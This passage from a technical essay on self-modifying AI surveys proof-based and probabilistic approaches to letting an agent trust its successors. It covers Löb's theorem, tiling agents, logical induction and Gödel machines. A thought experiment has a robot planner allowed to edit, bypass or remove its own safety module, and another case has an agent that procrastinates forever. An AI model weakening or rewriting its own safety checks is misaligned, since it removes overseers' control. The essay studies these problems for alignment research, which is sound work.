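which means that after some finite time the new version always does better than the old one. (As it stands, the condition ignores everything before $N$, so it would admit a component that parked the van for ten years and then drove slightly better. Steinhardt offered it only as an example.) Checking this for an arbitrary component is probably impossible, but the AI decides which components to propose, and it can pick ones that are easy to analyse.

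One method Steinhardt mentioned is to divide the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces. The AI draws an arrow from one piece to another if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second, so it only has to examine a finite diagram. Suppose the pieces for the delivery agent are "depot", "town streets" and "harbour road". If no chain of arrows leads from the depot to the harbour road, the van will never go there. The method rejects some harmless components, because a turn that is possible only in circumstances that never arise still adds an arrow. Steinhardt thought this was acceptable, and said such techniques had been very successful on fairly complex systems. He also suggested, more generally, that the AI could require a proof of safety for every proposed change.

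Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work begins with exactly this last requirement. Steinhardt believed his AI would be safe because it accepts only changes with a proof of safety, and a change with such a proof is safe. That reasoning is good, but the AI can't use it about its own successor. Fallenstein saw this as the difficulty, rather than the loss of changes that are safe but can't be proved safe. The AI would need the reasoning because it will build a second AI, which will build a third, and so on, and the millionth will rest on design principles that neither the programmers nor the first AI understand. Since they can't check that design in detail, they can only argue that the millionth AI is safe because its predecessor builds only safe AIs, which is true because of that AI's own predecessor, and so on back to the first.

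Program analysis establishes facts such as "this variable goes down by one on each pass, so the loop ends". Fallenstein's concern was a program that creates further programs, which eventually use whatever transistors they find in the world. To show that this will turn out well, a designer has to argue that each program will reason correctly about the next.

The two also disagreed widely about how much confidence is necessary. Fallenstein had explained in the MIRI interview that an AI has at least a 99% chance of keeping the same goals through a billion rewrites if each rewrite has a risk below one in 100 billion of changing them. Steinhardt had suggested using a martingale, a kind of random process that can bound the risk over very long periods even when every step is uncertain. For example, suppose a designer defines a danger score that is never negative and reaches 1 if the AI loses its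 goals. If the score starts at 0.01 and no permitted rewrite raises its expected value, the chance that the AI ever loses its goals is at most 1%, however many rewrites it makes.

Fallenstein agreed that this gives more flexibility, but most steps would still need extremely high confidence, which experiments can't provide. Simulating how a rewrite will turn out once the AI has spread through the solar system would require already having the solar system's resources. The same objection applies to the design another participant in the thread preferred, which tests its offspring in simulation instead of proving things about them. Someone also has to show that each rewrite doesn't raise the expected danger. If a rewrite changes how the AI will judge later rewrites, showing this again depends on trusting the AI's judgement.

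Steinhardt wanted a concrete case in which the obstacle does harm. Fallenstein offered only toy models and admitted that they couldn't describe a real self-rewriting AI that runs into it, because nobody could yet describe such an AI. With some hedges, Steinhardt accepted Fallenstein's summary of his view, which was that human reasoning suggests some other kind of reasoning is both safe enough for self-modification and not subject to Löb's theorem. Fallenstein doubted that ordinary human reasoning was reliable enough, and thought that if Steinhardt's mind were uploaded to a computer and tried to make billions of changes to itself, it would either lose its values or realise the danger and stop.

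The question was not settled, but Steinhardt's method does seem to work for a machine whose loop never changes. The same checker tests every new component, so no component has to verify another. This works because actions in his program can change only the state of the world, which doesn't include the loop. Fallenstein's argument applies once the component can build other programs or controls an arm that can reach the computer.

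### A robot that bakes cakes

Another participant in *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery* tried to make the dispute concrete with a thought experiment. An AI controls a robotic arm in a box with cooking tools, ingredients and a red button that kills a puppy. Its designers want good cakes, but above all they want the puppy to live. They add a safety module that vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. It also vetoes plans whose results it can't predict, such as throwing a tool at the wall. The thought experiment assumes that the module, the compilers and the hardware have no bugs.

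The cakes are poor, so the designers let the planner edit a copy of the AI's code and replace the whole program with the edited copy. The module must approve each edit, but an edit may change, bypass or remove the module. The participant asked whether the puppy was still safe, whether the AI could still improve, and whether the module would object to replacing bubble sort, a slow sorting routine, with merge sort.

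Unlike Yudkowsky's design, this one has a single rule. The module evaluates every plan by what might happen to the button, whether the plan is to stir the batter, edit the code or assemble a second robot from kitchen tools.

Whether merge sort passes depends on what the module has to prove. If it must prove that the edited AI will never press the button, it has to prove that every plan the edited AI carries out will be safe. Those are the plans that an exact copy of the module approves. Athena knows that such plans are safe, but a module that reasons by proof can't establish this in general about itself, so it vetoes merge sort, and by the same standard it couldn't approve leaving the code alone.

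The module could instead check whether the edited AI would be more dangerous than the present one. It can prove that the old and new routines return the same list, which shows that the edit adds no danger as long as the extra speed adds none. For edits to the module itself, this check becomes a version of the inclusion test: a new module may approve only plans that the present one would approve. Since edits are plans too, the same restriction applies to later modules, so the module can become faster or stricter.

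The module can't easily become more permissive. Suppose tossing dough is harmless, but the present module vetoes it because it can't predict where the dough will land. A module with a better model of physics would allow it. To adopt the new module, the present one would have to prove that every extra plan the new one approves leaves the button alone. It might be able to prove this by calculation for a narrow rule, such as allowing throws of up to 10 centimetres at the far end of the box. But it would have to assume the new module's predictions are correct to accept a rule that allows any plan the new module predicts to be safe.

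Allowing a small risk makes the module less strict, but the risks add up. If each edit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of leading to the puppy's death, a million edits carry a risk of about 63%.

The module treats the second robot the same way. If that robot's planner is as capable as the first robot's, the module can't predict what the new robot will do, so it vetoes the plan to build it. The single rule removes the asymmetry between rewriting and building, but only by blocking most ambitious plans of either kind. One participant judged the whole design, whose module was made without self-modification in mind, in much the same way, calling it "safe but unable to improve itself in effective ways".

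## How do agents without the division handle self-trust?

The safety module in the cake experiment applies one rule to every plan, so it blocks most improvements. Since 2013, several researchers have kept a single criterion for the whole agent but tried to make it less restrictive, either by changing the logic the agent reasons in or by replacing proof with degrees of belief. Yudkowsky himself took this approach with Herreshoff. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls their agents "tiling" because each approves successors much like itself, including their goals, and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

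A successor is worth building largely because it will think of things its builder hasn't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore want the builder to rely on general facts about the successor, such as "it acts only on valid proofs", without predicting its particular actions. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. The inclusion test follows the principle because it covers theorems that neither verifier has found yet. An agent with a single criterion must also show that acting on those theorems will turn out well.

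### Theories that trust the next theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff start with an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal or change nothing important. To build a successor with the same rule, the agent has to show that whatever the successor proves about its actions is true. Löb's theorem prevents the agent from showing this if both use the same theory. If each successor uses a weaker theory, the sequence eventually goes from Theory-1 to Theory-0 and ends there.

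One of their constructions uses an endless sequence of theories, $T_0, T_1, T_2, \ldots$, in which each theory trusts the next one instead of itself. All of them contain PA and trust it, so a line of successors never falls below that level. The simplest version fails. Suppose that $T_0$ has the axiom "whatever $T_1$ proves is true" for each sentence, $T_1$ has the same axiom about $T_2$, and so on. The theories differ only in their numbering, so $T_0$ can prove that raising every number by one turns a proof in $T_0$ into a proof in $T_1$. For a sentence $A$ that doesn't mention the numbering, $T_0$ then proves

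$$\Box_{T_0} A \;\to\; \Box_{T_1} A \;\to\; A$$

This is the reflection principle for $T_0$, so $T_0$ is inconsistent.

To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff attach a condition to each axiom. $T_n$ trusts $T_{n+1}$ only if $n$ does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF (the set theory ZFC without the axiom of choice). $T_n$ can check that one number and then use the axiom. But to renumber proofs in general, $T_0$ would need to prove that *no* number codes such a proof. That would mean proving that ZF is consistent, which $T_0$ can't do.

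With the repair, $T_0$ proves that ZF is inconsistent, which almost every mathematician believes to be false. $T_0$ can prove that if the condition held for every number, the renumbering would work and lead to a contradiction. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some number, which can happen only if ZF is inconsistent. If a customer offered the delivery agent a large reward for a contradiction in ZF, the agent could prove that a long enough search would find one, and might search forever.

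Their other construction, parametric polymorphism, uses one theory for every generation. The theory, $T_\kappa$, contains a symbol $\kappa$ for a whole number about which it has no further information, and for each formula $A$ it has the axiom

$$\kappa > 0 \;\to\; \big(\Box_{T_\kappa} A(\kappa) \to A(\kappa - 1)\big)$$

If a successor proves that its plan is safe for the next $\kappa$ steps, the builder may conclude that the plan is safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps, provided that $\kappa > 0$. $T_\kappa$ cannot prove that $\kappa > 0$, so it never has the full reflection principle.

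An induction shows that the theory is consistent. When $\kappa$ is 0, the axiom is vacuously true. Suppose that all the axioms are true when $\kappa$ is $n$. Everything $T_\kappa$ proves is then true for that value, so if it proves $A(\kappa)$, then $A(n)$ is true. This is what the axiom requires when $\kappa$ is $n+1$. One can therefore read $\kappa$ as any number, and a designer can conclude that the agent's plans are safe for any number of steps.

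A participant in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* argued that an agent of this kind never discovers anything about $\kappa$ and can always build another like itself. This was a reply to readers who thought the line of successors must still be finite, because an agent would eventually discover that $\kappa$ was too small. The approach is a real advance on the descending theories, although it is hard to say what $\kappa$ stands for, or what it would mean for an agent to believe a theorem that depends on it.

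### The agent that always waits

Fallenstein and Soares moved closer to expected utility. Their agent has a fallback policy that supplies a default action, such as "do nothing", and a suggester that may propose a different action with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the default action if the proof is invalid. As in Yudkowsky's division, a simple checker oversees an inventive part that is not fully trusted. But in this agent, installing a new verifier is an action like any other and has to pass the same test.

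Suppose that the agent wants to hand over to a successor of the same design. It can prove that this is at least as good as its present default if it can establish two things:

$$EU(\text{successor}) \;\ge\; EU(\text{new default}) \;\ge\; EU(\text{old default})$$

The right-hand inequality is an ordinary claim about the environment, which the agent may be able to prove. For the left-hand inequality, the agent can prove that the successor departs from the new default only when the successor has a proof that the departure does no harm. To conclude from this that the departure actually does no harm, the agent needs the reflection principle for the successor's theory.

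If the agent and its successor share a theory that includes this principle, Löb's theorem lets the agent prove that every action is at least as good as the new default. The delivery agent could then replace its 35-minute round with any other, including the one through the harbour.

Fallenstein and Soares also give an example, which they call the procrastination paradox, that doesn't depend on the details of formal logic. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a good argument that waiting again is fine. Either way, it concludes, the button gets pressed, so there is no harm in waiting. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

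An agent that reasons in ZFC can't complete the argument, because it can't prove that its later argument for waiting would be right, so it presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox, and warn that fixing the obstacle may bring the paradox back.

The division doesn't rule out procrastination either. Suppose the agent ignores later rewrites when it compares two object systems, and the value of pressing a button rises a little at each step, from 1 towards 2. At every step, the agent can prove that an object system that presses the button one step later is better than its present one, so it keeps replacing its object system and never presses the button.

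### Trust limited to some claims

Fallenstein and Soares offer a partial solution that uses a different sequence of theories, which Fallenstein found in 2013. Each theory trusts the next, as in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's construction, but all of them are sound, so none proves that ZF is inconsistent. The trust covers only claims that some condition holds at every step, where a computer can check the condition for any particular step. If the agent has a computable model of the town, the trust covers "The van never enters the harbour road". It doesn't cover "Someone will eventually press the button", because no finite number of steps without a press would refute that claim.

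A comparison of expected utilities doesn't obviously have this form, but discounting can give it the right one. The agent multiplies the utility it expects at each future step $t$ by a weight $\gamma_t$, and the weights add up to a finite total. Let $U_t$ be the expected utility at step $t$ after the proposed action, and $D_t$ the expected utility after the default, both between 0 and 1. The claim that the proposed action is at least as good is then equivalent to

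$$\text{for all } m, n: \quad \sum_{t=0}^{m} \gamma_t U_t + \sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty} \gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma_t D_t$$

The second sum on the left is the most that the steps after $m$ could add. If the weights, their total and the expected utilities are computable rational numbers, each case is a finite calculation. An agent using $T_n$ can therefore accept such a comparison from a later version that proves it in $T_{n+1}$, and since the indices go up, the sequence of rewrites never has to end.

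Discounting also removes the reason to wait in the original button example. If pressing now is worth 1 and pressing at the next step is worth 0.9, the agent can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing. But the designer has to accept an agent that gives less and less weight to the distant future.

The method doesn't transfer easily to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, whose default is to carry on as it is. The machine has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, so it needs an upper limit on what its present program might achieve. Because it can't prove its own theory consistent, it can't rule out that carrying on would lead it to find a faulty proof in favor of the best possible policy. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

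### Could the agent simply take soundness for granted?

An agent might not need to prove that its logic is sound, since people reason all day without doing so. Whether a theory is sound depends on what its symbols refer to, which can't be settled by manipulating the symbols. An agent that acts on its own proofs already assumes they are sound, so it could also trust anyone else's proofs in the same theory.

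This works for a proof the agent already has and can check. The difficulty arises when the delivery agent must decide in advance whether to let another computer drive the van.

If the agent assumes in that decision that its theory, $L$, is sound, it is much like the agent with the conditional rule in the 2011 dispute. It can trust a computer that reasons only in $L$, but not one that also assumes $L$ is sound. If the agent doesn't use the assumption, it behaves exactly as before, and the obstacle remains.

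A designer could build in a rule that lets the agent hand control to any machine that acts only on valid proofs in $L$, without requiring the agent to justify the rule. This could work, but it closely resembles Yudkowsky's division, in which the designer also supplies a rule the agent never has to justify.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Some of the difficulty comes from the demand for proof, so it is natural to ask whether an agent that works with probabilities could do better. One problem is that a valid proof stays valid whatever the agent learns later, whereas a probability can go down. The delivery agent may be 95% sure that a bridge is open, then hear of a flood and drop to 10%. A better-informed successor may therefore reject a plan that its builder would have accepted, without either making a mistake. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents*, Yudkowsky gave this as the reason why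 separating a suggester from a verifier would not work for expected-utility agents. (Fallenstein and Soares's agent avoids the problem by proving theorems *about* expected utilities.)

In 2013 Paul Christiano, working with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, proposed a way for an agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the main principle. If $P(A)$ is the probability the agent assigns to a sentence $A$, then for any numbers $a$ and $b$,

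$$a < P(A) < b \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P\big(a < P(\text{'}A\text{'}) < b\big) = 1$$

The inner $P$ is a symbol in the agent's own language that the agent uses to describe its beliefs. If the agent gives $A$ a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, the agent is certain that its probability for $A$ is in that range.

The principle uses strict inequalities because an agent can't always be certain of the exact probabilities it assigns. Let $G$ be the sentence "the agent gives $G$ a probability below 0.3". If $P(G)$ were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, so it would be certain of $G$, and $P(G)$ would be 1. If $P(G)$ were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that $G$ was false, and $P(G)$ would be 0. So $P(G)$ has to be exactly 0.3, but the agent can't be certain of that, or it would be certain that $G$ was false. It is certain only that the value lies within any given margin of 0.3, such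 as between 0.2999 and 0.3001. Since $G$ is the claim that the value is below 0.3, the agent gives that a probability of 0.3, and gives 0.7 to the value being 0.3 or more.

This loss is much smaller than the one Löb's theorem imposes on a proof-based agent. The system gives an agent nearly complete knowledge of its own beliefs, but the proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that suitable probabilities exist without giving a way to compute them. According to the announcement, nobody had yet shown how a self-modifying agent would use these probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares later reported that the system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do.

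Accurate beliefs about one's beliefs don't guarantee good decisions either. A participant in the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* described a choice between option A, which pays 10 unless a certain sentence is true, and option B, which pays 5. The sentence is like $G$ but with 0.1 in place of 0.3, so its probability is 0.1 and A should be worth 9. But the principle seems to allow an agent that is almost certain to take B and believes the sentence would probably be true if it took A. The agent then values A at less than 5, so it takes B, as it expected to. Another participant had seen similar cases, and explained that the principle needn't hold for beliefs conditional on an action the agent is sure it won't take.

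### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and others developed a computable alternative in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes longer. It could supply the probability missing from the delivery agent's sum, the 99.9% chance that the verifier is correct.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains logical induction through betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts even though together they are sure to lose money. Traditional arguments for the laws of probability require a person to avoid every Dutch book, and assume that the bookmaker can work out every logical consequence of the person's beliefs. No computer can meet that standard for hard mathematics. A logical inductor only has to avoid Dutch books that are easy to find. A bet is harder to find if it takes a longer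 description or more computing time.

The theorem of Garrabrant and others on self-trust concerns what an inductor believes about its own later beliefs. Let $P_n$ be its probabilities on day $n$, and let $m$ be a later day. Roughly,

$$P_n\big(A \mid P_m(A) > p\big) \;\gtrsim\; p$$

If the inductor supposes that it will later give $A$ a probability above $p$, it already gives $A$ a probability of at least about $p$. The symbol $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall tends to zero as $n$ grows. (The exact theorem blurs the cut-off at $p$, because a sentence like $G$ could otherwise exploit it.)

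A proof-based agent can't have this kind of trust. The inductor relies on conclusions it hasn't reached yet, without working them out in advance or moving to a weaker theory. But the result holds only in the limit, so it gives no guarantee for any particular day, and an agent that makes one disastrous rewrite early on can't benefit from better beliefs later. The theorem also covers only trust in a later stage of the same process, not in a successor that forms its beliefs by a different method. The inclusion test, by contrast, lets the delivery agent adopt any verifier that provably admits no new theorems, however that verifier works.

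### Do expected-utility agents leave themselves alone?

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to change itself. They say one agent trusts another if, given the chance, the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description on the same problem, defines a set of properties as tiling if, whenever predecessor and successor both have them, no self-modification will change them. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggests that results about self-trust might be simpler there than for logical reasoning.

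An agent might also want to rewrite itself for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads they ask the agent for \$10, and on tails they give it \$100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $0.5 \times (-10) + 0.5 \times 100 = 45$ dollars on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that decides by its latest information would refuse. Before the toss, it therefore has a reason to turn itself into an agent that pays.

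Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in, so it pays the \$10 without needing to rewrite itself first.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour directly. This short proof shows little about trust, because the agent makes a single decision and never has to rely on a later one, which goes against the Vingean principle.

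In Dai's original version, the agent chooses each response separately. This is more realistic, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and before the second press someone erases its memory of the first and tells it that this is the second try. It earns \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press is red with probability $q$, pressing red is worth an expected $5q$ dollars and pressing green $10(1-q)$, so it presses red whenever $q$ is above two thirds. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself as the version that chooses all its responses at once.

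Demski and colleagues assume that no such problems arise, and that a rewrite can change only one later response and can't install another rewrite. They argue that under these assumptions the agent has no reason to rewrite itself. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A rewrite that forces a certain later response is worth the same as going through the outward motions of the rewrite and giving that response anyway.
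2. This is no better than the best available combination of an ordinary action now and a response later.
3. The agent knows that its later response will be the one its decision theory recommends, and it expects this to do at least as well as the response in the best combination.
4. So some ordinary action is at least as good as the rewrite.

The agent doesn't have to know which response it will give, so the result is consistent with the Vingean principle. But line 3 requires it to know how good the response will be. The delivery agent would have to know that tomorrow's round will take 33 minutes before it knew which round that was. Demski and colleagues regard this as a strong assumption and call it almost a violation of the principle.

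*Tiling Without Omniscience* loosens the assumption by allowing an error in the agent's estimate. A rewrite can then look better than the best ordinary action by at most the size of that error. If the delivery agent underrates its future choice by the equivalent of 2 minutes, a rewrite can look at most 2 minutes better. The incentive to rewrite disappears entirely only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across every response that a rewrite might change.

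The proof also needs expectations about expectations, which a realistic agent would have to compute. Logical induction is the obvious way to compute them, but it fits badly with an updateless agent, which bases its decisions on its early beliefs. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has had no time to compute. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on those beliefs would lead to a tiling theorem for agents with limited computing power, but they haven't yet proved one.

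The table compares these approaches with Yudkowsky's division.

| Approach | What the agent can trust | What it relies on | Is strength kept? | Does it handle expected utility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part design | A new verifier, compared with the old one | A sound first theory and a fixed rule for replacing verifiers | It need not fall, but it can't grow | For the object system, with an extra assumption if the benefit depends on later proofs |
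| Theories with a condition (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff) | The next theory in the sequence | Theories that prove ZF inconsistent | Yes, never below PA | Only in a crude extension |
| Parametric polymorphism (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff) | The same theory, for one step fewer | An unspecified number $\kappa$ above zero | Yes | Only in a crude extension |
| Fallenstein and Soares | Later proofs that a checkable condition always holds | A sequence of sound theories and a computable utility | Yes, for claims of this form | Yes, with discounting |
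| Probabilistic reflection | Its own probabilities, within any margin | Probabilities that nobody knows how to compute | Yes | No working decision rule |
| Logical induction | Its own later probabilities, in the limit | Enough time for its beliefs to improve | Yes | Not by itself |
| Demski and colleagues | Its own later choices | Knowledge of how good those choices will be | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Yes |

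## Is there anything to gain from letting the meta-system change?

A two-part agent can replace its verifier with one of equal strength but not with a stronger one, so a designer might ask why the agent should ever replace it. The inclusion test gives no reason to do so because, as Yudkowsky noticed, it doesn't rank the verifiers that pass.

### Ranking the admissible verifiers

If the candidates are ranked by speed alone, the winner is a verifier that rejects every proof without reading it. This verifier is useless, yet it passes the inclusion test.

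The agent can avoid this by comparing speeds only among candidates that accept exactly the same theorems as its current verifier, which was Wei Dai's condition. The designer would have to build in the preference for speed as a rule rather than an axiom, because an axiom could contradict what the other axioms imply about utility.

Even among equivalent verifiers, "faster" is ambiguous. A candidate might check a proof in a tenth of the time but lack the rule that derives $A \to C$ directly from $A \to B$ and $B \to C$. It accepts the same theorems, but a proof that used the rule once now needs four more lines. If a blind search has ten possible next lines at every point, four more lines mean 10,000 times as many candidate proofs. Even checking each one ten times as fast, the agent takes 1,000 times as long to find a proof of that theorem.

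The important measure is how long the system takes to find a useful theorem, which depends on the proof searcher as well as the verifier. Yudkowsky remarked on 22 October 2004 that he hadn't seen the Gödel machine paper address how the system decides which proofs to try. Schmidhuber does give the searcher a starting policy, which assigns a prior probability to each proof technique, and suggests that the machine might improve its search by changing those probabilities. In the two-part design, that is a change to the object system, so the inclusion test doesn't apply to it.

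In some environments, the useless verifier is also the best one. Schmidhuber describes tasks where the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action forever, as quickly as possible. There it may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher, and a verifier would only take up time. So no ranking of verifiers by theorems and speed is right for every environment. Ranking by expected utility would be right, but it requires the premise that accepted proofs lead to good rewrites, which the agent can't prove. The designer has to settle for a rule of thumb, such as "same theorems, less time".

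### How much could a faster search be worth?

In the comments on his 2011 post, Christiano described what a self-improving machine might gain. His machine spends half its allotted time searching for a better version of itself and the other half on its task. It doubles the speed of its proof searcher in the first quarter of its time, again in the next eighth, again in the next sixteenth, and so on.

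For a delivery agent with 16 weeks to live, the schedule looks like this.

| Phase | Length | Speed | Search done, in weeks at the original speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 weeks | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 weeks | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 week | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | half a week | 8 | 4 |

Each phase is half as long as the one before and runs twice as fast, so each does the same amount of search. As fractions of the whole lifetime, after $n$ phases,

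$$\text{time used} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}, \qquad \text{search done} = \frac{n}{4}$$

The amount of search done grows without limit, while the time used never reaches one half. After ten phases, the agent has done 40 weeks' worth of search and still has about 79 minutes of its first eight weeks left. It now runs 1,024 times as fast as at the start, so one more week of searching would get through almost 20 years' worth.

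The schedule assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of search. If each took 1.5 times as much search as the last, the phases would take 4 weeks, 3 weeks, 2.25 weeks and so on, and fill the whole 16 weeks. If each took twice as much as the last, every phase would last 4 weeks, and only two would fit into the first half. The doublings also couldn't go on forever, because a verifier has to read a proof to check it.

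Christiano's objection is more basic. At its original speed, the agent would search for eight weeks. On the schedule, it completes the same amount of searching in six weeks, by the end of phase 2. If it goes through proofs in the original order, the slower agent would also have found everything it has found by then. From phase 3 onwards, it reaches only proofs that the original agent would never have reached. To justify the speed-up, the agent has to show that acting on those proofs is safe, and by Christiano's earlier argument from Löb's theorem, it can't do this in the obvious way.

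He concluded that the machine would be only about twice as fast as a particular proof searcher that doesn't reason about itself. He didn't show the calculation, but the time budget suggests where the figure comes from. If the agent can't act on extra proofs, a faster search only saves time. Even an instant search would free only the eight weeks set aside for it, so the agent could drive for 16 weeks instead of eight.

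A reader of the post had reached a similar limit with a different argument. If a machine solves its task by turning into a better one, the original machine has solved the task too, so the new machine can save only the time the original spent searching, which is at most half. Christiano answered that the interesting comparison was with a less reflective design, where the gain could have been large. He claimed only that a machine would need some justification other than the intuitive one, not that he had proved such a gain impossible.

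The two-part design does offer a gain from changing the meta-system, but only for the verifier. Because the inclusion test ignores utility, the agent can install a faster verifier without proving that more search is safe, and can then act on proofs it would otherwise never have reached. This does no harm if the first theory is sound, though the agent hasn't shown that it is safe because the designer decided in advance not to require that.

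The gain from a faster verifier depends on how much of the search time is spent on checking. If checking takes 80% of the time, a verifier that took no time would make the search five times as fast, which is a little over two doublings. The proof searcher takes the other 20%, and a faster searcher has to pass the expected-utility test. New rules of inference could help more than faster checking, because they reduce the number of candidates the searcher has to go through.

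### Why not leave the meta-program alone?

If there is so little to gain from the verifier, it may be simpler never to change it. The participant in *AI reflection problem* who proposed an unchangeable meta-program no longer saw why Yudkowsky wanted a machine that could rewrite its own meta level. In this proposal, a fixed program $M$ contains a utility function and a prior probability distribution over ways the world might be, and works slowly through all the proofs in some formal system. A second program, $O$, acts in the world. Whenever $M$ proves that another program would achieve higher expected utility than $O$, it replaces $O$ with that program and keeps searching. It stops if it proves that the current $O$ is optimal.

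The participant argued that keeping $M$ fixed loses very little. A machine that could rewrite $M$ might take a century to find its first rewrite. A fixed $M$ can use the same century to find a way to make $O$ self-modifying, so the machine keeps most of the speed-up and is much easier to reason about. It is hard to dispute that the freedom to change the search program can't help until the first rewrite is done, because any machine has to find that rewrite with the program its designer gave it.

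The participant also expected $M$ to find many easy improvements to $O$ without running into Löb's theorem. That is true of improvements to sorting routines, but a self-modifying $O$ is harder. If the new $O$ will rewrite itself based on proofs in $M$'s own theory, $M$ has to prove that those proofs are reliable, which Löb's theorem prevents.

It can if $O$ reasons in a weaker theory. Let $M$ reason in ZFC and $O$ in PA, and let both use the same computable model of the town, so that claims about rounds and driving times become claims of arithmetic. ZFC proves that every theorem of PA is true. The new $O$ could then be a two-part machine with its own verifier and inclusion test. The short induction given earlier shows that every verifier in such a line is sound, but the agent couldn't carry it out because it couldn't prove that its first verifier was sound. $M$ can prove this about $O$'s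 first verifier, so it can complete the induction, and a single approval of $O$ covers any number of later verifiers.

In this arrangement, the agent has a verifier that changes, inside an object system that a fixed program has approved. $M$'s slowness matters only until that approval. But $O$ can never act on mathematics beyond PA, no matter how much it improves.

$M$ may also have little to do afterwards. To replace a self-modifying $O$, it has to prove that a rival would do better than everything $O$ might turn into, which requires an upper limit on $O$'s future performance. To stop, it has to prove that $O$ is optimal. It may never prove either, and would then keep using its share of the processor without any benefit. If that share is half, $O$ runs at half the speed it could.

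### Schmidhuber's case for changing everything

Schmidhuber thinks that fixed provers waste far more than that. His examples are two designs by Marcus Hutter. One, HSEARCH, solves precisely defined problems, such as factorising a number into primes. It searches proofs in order of size for programs that provably solve the problem within a stated time, and meanwhile runs the one with the best guarantee so far. It is as fast as the fastest program that provably solves the problem, apart from a factor barely above 1 and an added constant. The constant doesn't depend on the number being factorised, but it may be enormous.

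The other, AIXI($t$,$l$), is a version of AIXI with limits on computation. Before it first acts, it examines every proof up to $L$ bits long, which takes on the order of $L \cdot 2^L$ steps. For $L = 100$ that is about $10^{32}$ steps, or roughly 4 quadrillion years at a billion steps a second. Then, each time it acts, it runs up to $2^l$ programs, where $l$ is the maximum program length. Neither design can ever reduce the computation it requires, whereas a Gödel machine might.

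The comparison is a weaker argument against the fixed $M$ of 2011. AIXI($t$,$l$) consults its whole collection of programs at every step, whereas $O$ runs on its own between replacements, so a slow $M$ delays improvements without slowing $O$ down. In one of Schmidhuber's own examples, a Gödel machine uses AIXI($t$,$l$) as its problem solver in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever brings the highest reward. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should break off the long preparation and start pressing. That rewrite changes only the problem solver, so a fixed $M$ could make it too.

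A Gödel machine's search for its first rewrite also has a large constant factor, whatever the machine can change later. If a proof technique $w$ would find the proof needed for that rewrite in $f$ steps, the initial searcher needs on the order of $f/P(w)$ steps, where $P(w)$ is the technique's prior probability. For a technique of 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, $P(w)$ can be as low as $10^{-20}$.

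Schmidhuber's other argument is his optimality theorem, which assumes a formally definable utility function and consistent axioms. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, starting that rewrite immediately is worth more than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another. This follows because the value of continuing the search in the target theorem already includes whatever the searcher might find later.

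So the machine isn't greedy. Suppose the delivery agent has found a 33-minute round to replace its 35-minute one, and its searcher would find a 30-minute round tomorrow. A rewrite that adopts the 33-minute round and stops searching would fail, at least if the agent has many days of driving left, but one that adopts it and keeps searching might pass.

Schmidhuber's phrase "globally optimal" has a narrower meaning here than it seems to. The theorem compares a rewrite with what this searcher would find from these axioms. If a 25-minute round exists but the searcher would never find it, the 33-minute round can still count as optimal. The theorem also doesn't imply that the machine will ever make a rewrite, and Fallenstein and Soares concluded that the machine can't prove any rewrite strictly better.

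Schmidhuber also relies on his collapse of all meta-levels into one when people ask what would stop later rewrites from being destructive. He answers that the proof of the first rewrite already covers them. For a new verifier, though, such a proof needs the reflection principle. A two-part agent can install a new verifier because it proves much less about it.

Most of the improvements Schmidhuber lists don't involve the verifier. The machine might divide its time differently between searching and acting, or run experiments to learn about its environment. If it knew it would run for 100 years, it might spend ten of them building faster hardware. All of these belong to the object system, so a two-part agent can attempt them if it can prove that they are worthwhile. The clearest exception is a change of axioms. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might replace its original axioms with theorems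 derived from them, or keep the axioms and add the theorems. Both changes pass the inclusion test, and an agent that adds a much-used theorem no longer has to derive it each time.

### The bar on new axioms

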